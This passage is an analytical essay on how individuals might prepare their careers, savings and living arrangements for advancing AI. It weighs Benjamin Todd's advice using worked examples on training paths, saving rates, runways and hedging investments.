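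Employment in exposed jobs can fall without unemployment rising, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and works in a hotel still counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed work offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was only 1.9% lower. Together, the studies suggest that young people have found it harder to enter exposed office jobs, but not that more of them are out of work. AI is a plausible cause, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show how much it contributed.

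### Who will train the senior staff?

Top-heavy firms still need experienced people, most of whom start as juniors. Suppose a profession has 100 senior posts and each senior stays for 20 years, so it needs five new seniors a year. If a junior post lasts five years and half of all juniors get promoted, firms must hire ten juniors a year and employ 50 at any time. If AI lets them manage with 20 juniors, they will hire four a year and produce only two new seniors a year. The shortage would take years to appear, and a firm that trained extra juniors might lose them to competitors that trained none.

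AI might solve part of the problem by reducing the need for seniors or by teaching juniors faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes research in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers', apparently by passing on the methods of the best staff. An assistant can explain a valuation model on a new analyst's first day, but it may be less able to teach the judgement that comes from handling a difficult client. In the ADP data, experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on this kind of practical knowledge.

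For a graduate, this complicates the advice to skip entry-level jobs. If few firms train juniors, trained people will become scarce, so a junior job with a serious mentor may be worth more than an impressive title at a startup where nobody has time to teach.

### What if everyone follows the advice?

Some of Todd's advice works no matter how many people follow it. If every accountant learned to use AI well, clients would get cheaper and better accounts. But the extra pay for being unusually good with AI would shrink, because the skill would no longer be scarce.

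Competition for particular jobs is a harder limit. If 1,000 graduates want 100 jobs at growing firms, at most 100 will get one, however well they all prepare. Side projects can create new jobs, but only for people who find customers.

In a 2026 SuperDataScience interview, *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd says that there is no solid ground and that people should keep moving to the current bottleneck. If many people move to the same bottleneck, they will remove it sooner. His advice to specialise according to one's unusual strengths is therefore more useful than any list of recommended jobs, because it leads different people to different work.

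### Three scenarios and two kinds of planner

How long a person should train depends on how fast AI progresses. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios. In the fast one, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the slow one, current methods become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

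Todd thinks a student and a senior official should plan for different scenarios. In the fast scenario, AGI might arrive before a student starting college has graduated. After ten years in government, that student might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much, so it makes sense for them to prepare for the middle scenario. An official who already has influence gains less from further preparation and can concentrate on the fast scenario.

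Todd is discussing social impact here, and only part of his reasoning applies to job security. Younger people still gain more from building career capital because they have more years to benefit from it. But someone trying to do good can prepare for a single scenario while others prepare for the rest, whereas someone trying to earn a living has to get by in whichever scenario occurs. People seeking impact may also have reason to give the fast scenario extra weight, since few others are ready for it, but that doesn't make it more likely to determine a student's income. For job security, a student should weigh each scenario by its actual probability and avoid plans that fail badly in any of them. The official has fewer working years left to recover the cost of retraining, and might do better to protect an existing position.

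In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd says that many of the forecasters whose records he most respects told him in February 2026 that there could be a 10% chance of automated AI research that year. He also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who has put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, and thinks many researchers at the leading companies would agree. Clark's figure would make the fast scenario more likely than the other two combined. These forecasts make long training riskier, but they concern what AI can do, and employers may keep paying people for some time after AI reaches that point.

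### A 22-year-old chooses between medicine and a two-year course

Suppose a 22-year-old can start either an eight-year medical path or a two-year technical course in January 2027. A third option is to take the course, work for three years, and start medicine in 2032 only if AI progress has stalled. Assume that a year's pay is one unit in the technical job and two units for a doctor, and that demand for both jobs ends after 2031 in the fast scenario and after 2038 in the middle one. In the slow scenario, the person works until 65.

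| Plan | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine now | 0 | 8 | 70 |
| Two-year course only | 3 | 10 | 41 |
| Course now, medicine later if AI stalls | 3 | 10 | 63 |

The figures ignore fees, pay during medical training and any rise in wages before full automation. On these assumptions, medicine now earns more on average than the third plan if the chance of the slow scenario is above about 30%, and less if it is below about 22%. In between, which plan earns more depends on how likely the other two scenarios are. Someone who can't afford to finish training with debts and no job might prefer the third plan even if the chance of the slow scenario is above 30%.

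This result supports Todd's caution about long training, but it depends heavily on assuming that demand for doctors ends when demand for technicians does. If the law still required human doctors and hospitals paid them until the end of 2040, medicine would bring in 12 units even in the fast scenario, compared with 3 from the course. But Todd suggests that nurses advised by AI may take over work that now requires a doctor, which could reduce demand much sooner. The applicant therefore needs a view on medical licensing and robotics as well as on when AGI will arrive. A hands-on specialty such as surgery would be safer than one that consists mostly of diagnosis.

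## How much to save and how to stay flexible

Savings make a career choice like the 22-year-old's easier to reverse, because they let someone leave a shrinking field, retrain or wait for a better job. Todd advises people to save more than they otherwise would. In the Future of Life Institute's August 2025 interview, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, he describes the plan as staying one step ahead of automation, earning well while that lasts, and living off the savings if machines eventually do everything.

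### Todd's case for saving more

Todd thinks people should plan for the futures in which their choices make a difference, unless they are something like 99% sure those futures won't happen. This is his reply to people who expect AGI to bring either death or abundance and conclude that savings won't matter. He also thinks saving too little is the worse mistake, because someone who spends everything and then sees no AGI has no pension, while spending an extra 20% a year for five years might buy only another holiday.

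He supports this with Merton's portfolio problem, a standard finance model of how much wealth to spend each year and how to invest the rest. Todd says that even a large allowance for money becoming useless justifies spending only 1% or 2% more. In the basic version of the model, if someone living off investments faces a yearly chance *h* that money stops mattering, the share of wealth they should spend each year rises by *h*/*γ*, where *γ* measures how much they dislike risk. If *h* is 5% and *γ* is 3, the share rises by about 1.7 percentage points. That fits Todd's figure, but someone with $500,000 who would normally spend 4% of it a year would go from spending $20,000 to about $28,000. If *h* is 20%, they would spend about $53,000. The model supports Todd's view that nobody should spend everything, but it implies that people who expect AGI soon should spend noticeably more.

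His larger argument concerns a third outcome, in which AI transforms the economy and money still buys things. Companies would need huge investment to build chips and robots, so capital would be scarce and returns high. Todd suggests that savings could grow 100-fold or more and buy things nobody can buy today, such as extra years of healthy life. That would take returns of about 58% a year over ten years, or 26% a year over twenty. At 7% a year, money only doubles in ten years. Todd's figure is a guess about an economy unlike any so far, and savers would earn such returns only if they bought the right assets before prices reflected the boom.

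### How long savings last

A runway, meaning enough savings to live on for some months without income, is worth having even without 100-fold returns. In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said that 10% unemployment could be quite likely, partly because change may come so fast. He gave the example of an AI that can do 0.5% of a job in the first year and improves eightfold each year, so that it can do 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and practically all of it in the fourth. In that example, a worker who starts saving only when AI can do a third of the job has about a year left.

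As an illustration, take someone with take-home pay of $5,000 a month who starts with no savings and earns no interest:

| Share of pay saved | Saved in a year | Monthly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $4,500 | 1.3 months |
| 20% | $12,000 | $4,000 | 3 months |
| 40% | $24,000 | $3,000 | 8 months |
| 50% | $30,000 | $2,500 | 12 months |

Doubling the saving rate from 20% to 40% more than doubles the runway, because the person also gets used to living on less.

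An AI-generated abstract of Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) lists long-term, fixed-rate debt among the things that may prove advantageous in an AI boom. If a boom pushed up interest rates, someone who had borrowed earlier would keep paying the old rate while earning the new, higher returns. But higher rates can also reduce the price of assets people already own, including houses and bonds, so the borrower could still lose money. Todd doesn't mention debt when he discusses saving in the 2025 interview, so it shouldn't be treated as central to his advice.

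Suppose the person saving 40% borrows $150,000 to invest, over 30 years at a fixed 7%, and then loses the job. The payments are about $1,000 a month, so the $24,000 lasts 6 months instead of 8. Cutting other spending to $2,000 a month would stretch the savings to 12 months without the loan, but only to 8 with it. The borrower could sell the investments, though the sale might not repay the loan if prices had fallen.

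A mortgage that replaces rent adds less risk than a loan for buying shares, but a tenant can usually move somewhere cheaper faster than an owner can sell. The deposit can also use up a buyer's savings. *Which investments for aligned AI outcomes* says that buying a home would take all of its author's wealth and still require a loan.

### Investing in the industry that threatens one's job

The abstract of Todd's 2024 post also mentions "targeted investments". One contributor to *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, plans to buy shares in companies building AGI as a hedge against losing work to automation. This makes some sense for an accountant, because the shares may rise if AI replaces accountants. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares may fall, but the accountant's job is safer.

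The weakness of this plan is that AI shares can fall for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Suppose chip stocks lose a quarter of their value because investors start to doubt that spending on data centres will pay off soon. The accountant would lose a quarter of the hedge, but AI would still threaten the job just as much. If the accountant kept all $24,000 from the earlier example in chip stocks, the runway would shrink from 8 months to 6.

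People who follow Todd's career advice most closely have more to lose from such a fall. He recommends startups that apply AI and trades that serve data centres, and both depend on the same investment boom as the shares. A data-centre electrician with savings in chip companies could lose work and money at the same time. A fund that holds shares in many industries is a better hedge for that worker.

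A few months of falling prices wouldn't refute Todd's forecast of a boom, because they would be weak evidence about returns over twenty years. But the risk of such a fall is a good reason to keep a runway in cash and invest only money that can stay invested through a crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander advises against keeping 75% of one's money in Google stock, whether or not one works there.

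Land may also become more valuable because its supply is fixed. Todd thinks the price of rural land would depend on how much solar energy it receives and whether someone could build a robot factory there. Central city land would be a luxury, and its price would depend on whether rich people still wanted to live near the Seine, for example, once they no longer had to work nearby. These predictions are too speculative to justify buying a house, and few people can buy land without taking on debt that would make their savings run out sooner.

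### Will savings still matter after AGI?

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L imagines AI that can do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people. People could no longer get ahead by selling their labour, so what they already owned would matter more. L Rudolf L expects money to survive unless a single AI system plans everything, because prices carry information that an economy needs. L Rudolf L also argues that governments and companies that no longer need workers have less reason to care about them, a political problem that private savings don't solve.

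Alexander replies to this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. His first reason for doubting it is that AI may kill everyone. In the later open thread, he calls rule by a small group of technology owners a serious concern, but more as a threat to democracy and freedom than as a threat of poverty for any particular reader.

Others expect savings to matter less because everyone will have plenty. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, by a researcher who expects AGI within a decade, favours spending now because the future will probably go either very well or very badly. A commenter on the post argues that once goods are abundant, time becomes the main limit on what people can enjoy, so the average person would eventually need less money.

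Todd's best guess is that governments would keep redistributing wealth, which weakens his case for saving. He estimates that the United States already taxes roughly 30% of GDP and spends much of it on welfare, so the same rates in a much richer economy would fund large payments. If wages fell while a few owners became trillionaires, he thinks voters would demand more. He thinks redistribution would fail mainly if an authoritarian government could ignore its population, or if one company became too powerful to tax. But such a government might not respect savings either, so savings are most valuable in the narrower case where the state protects property but redistributes little.

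Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he has stopped saving for retirement because he expects a catastrophe. Stopping entirely makes sense only if catastrophe is close to certain. Someone who sees an 80% chance of it before they retire should value a dollar in a pension at 20 cents, which may justify saving much less. But the first few thousand dollars of a pension make a big difference to an old person who has nothing else. People who don't save for retirement still need a runway, since someone who expects the world to end in ten years could still lose their job in two.

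| Future | Whose argument depends on it | Do savings help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | Soares | Only until it happens |
| Wages collapse and the state protects property but shares little | L Rudolf L | Yes, a great deal |
| Governments share AI wealth widely | People who expect abundance | Mainly for scarce things, such as land |
| Partial automation lasts for decades | Narayanan | Yes, for job loss, retraining and retirement |

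A commenter on *How to hopefully ethically make money off of AGI* concedes that existing property wouldn't help much after a revolution like Russia's in 1917, but still thinks it's worth preparing for other futures.

### Citizenship, cities and the countryside

If governments do share AI wealth, a person's citizenship will matter. Todd suggests citizenship of a country likely to have a lot of that wealth, and the abstract of his 2024 post names the United States and its close allies. One reason, given in the discussion of investments for aligned AI, is that European countries would find it harder to tax the AI companies if they were all American.

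Todd thought that someone entering the US on a work visa might be able to apply for citizenship after five to seven years. That is optimistic, because applicants generally need five years as permanent residents, and getting that status can take years. Todd isn't moving there himself and calls it too much of a personal sacrifice. In his 2025 article, he also advises against tying oneself too closely to a single country, which is hard to reconcile with spending most of a decade qualifying for one passport. A second citizenship adds options once a person has it, so the plan suits people who would like to live in that country anyway.

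His advice on where to live also seems inconsistent, but the recommendations address different dangers. In the audio version of the June 2025 article, 80,000 Hours recommends a large city with many types of opportunity. A city helps someone who loses a job and needs another. The abstract of the 2024 post recommends a safe location outside urban centres, and in the August 2025 interview Todd says he likes the idea of living in the countryside. He says it would make him less stressed and a bit safer from a pandemic or nuclear attack. He moved to the countryside early in the COVID pandemic and found the following year much more pleasant.

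Todd writes for a living, so he can leave a city more easily than a nurse or an office manager. People who depend on a local employer probably do better to stay near jobs and agree with a friend or relative on a place to go in an emergency. They could also decide in advance what would make them leave. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Todd followed a forecast of the chance of a nuclear strike on London, which let him ignore most other news.

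### Staying informed and calm

Todd advises people to get to know a few people who follow AI closely, so they have someone to ask how good a breakthrough really is when a company announces one. His interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that he had learned about COVID early and still found nothing useful to do. Todd thought Docker had been unlucky. Some people had saved money or hedged their investments in time, and 80,000 Hours could have helped more readers by publishing its COVID advice a week earlier.

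Todd compares an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, to the first weeks of COVID continuing without end. Following everything would be exhausting, so he suggests choosing perhaps five good sources and reading them once a day or once a week, with some time completely offline. His other mental health advice is ordinary: exercise, time with friends, healthy routines, and perhaps a therapist or coach. Some of these habits are also part of the personal effectiveness he recommends as a work skill.

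He also advises people to put off work that AI will do much better in five years, and to do sooner whatever will be worth less later. He followed this rule in his own writing by covering AI first, since he could return to effective altruism if AI progress turned out to be slow. More controversially, he suggests that people who are truly indifferent between starting a family now and in five years might wait. He acknowledges that for many people waiting would be a real sacrifice. Fertility declines with age, so a couple who wait could lose the chance to have children.

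### Which steps most people can afford

Much of this advice assumes spare money or freedom to move. Someone who takes home $2,500 a month and needs $2,300 for essentials can save $200 a month, so a year of saving covers only about one month of essentials. Many people with so little left over can't emigrate, buy land or pay for therapy. Avoiding a new car loan may help them more than any choice of investment, because it keeps their monthly costs down if they lose their job.

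*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, which recommends Todd's post, favours cheap preparation that is useful in many situations, takes about a week and costs a few hundred pounds. A small cash reserve, a few well-informed friends and better sleep would all help even in Todd's slow scenario, where AI progress stalls for decades. Borrowing to buy AI shares, or moving abroad only to get part of the wealth from AI, could leave a person worse off in that scenario.
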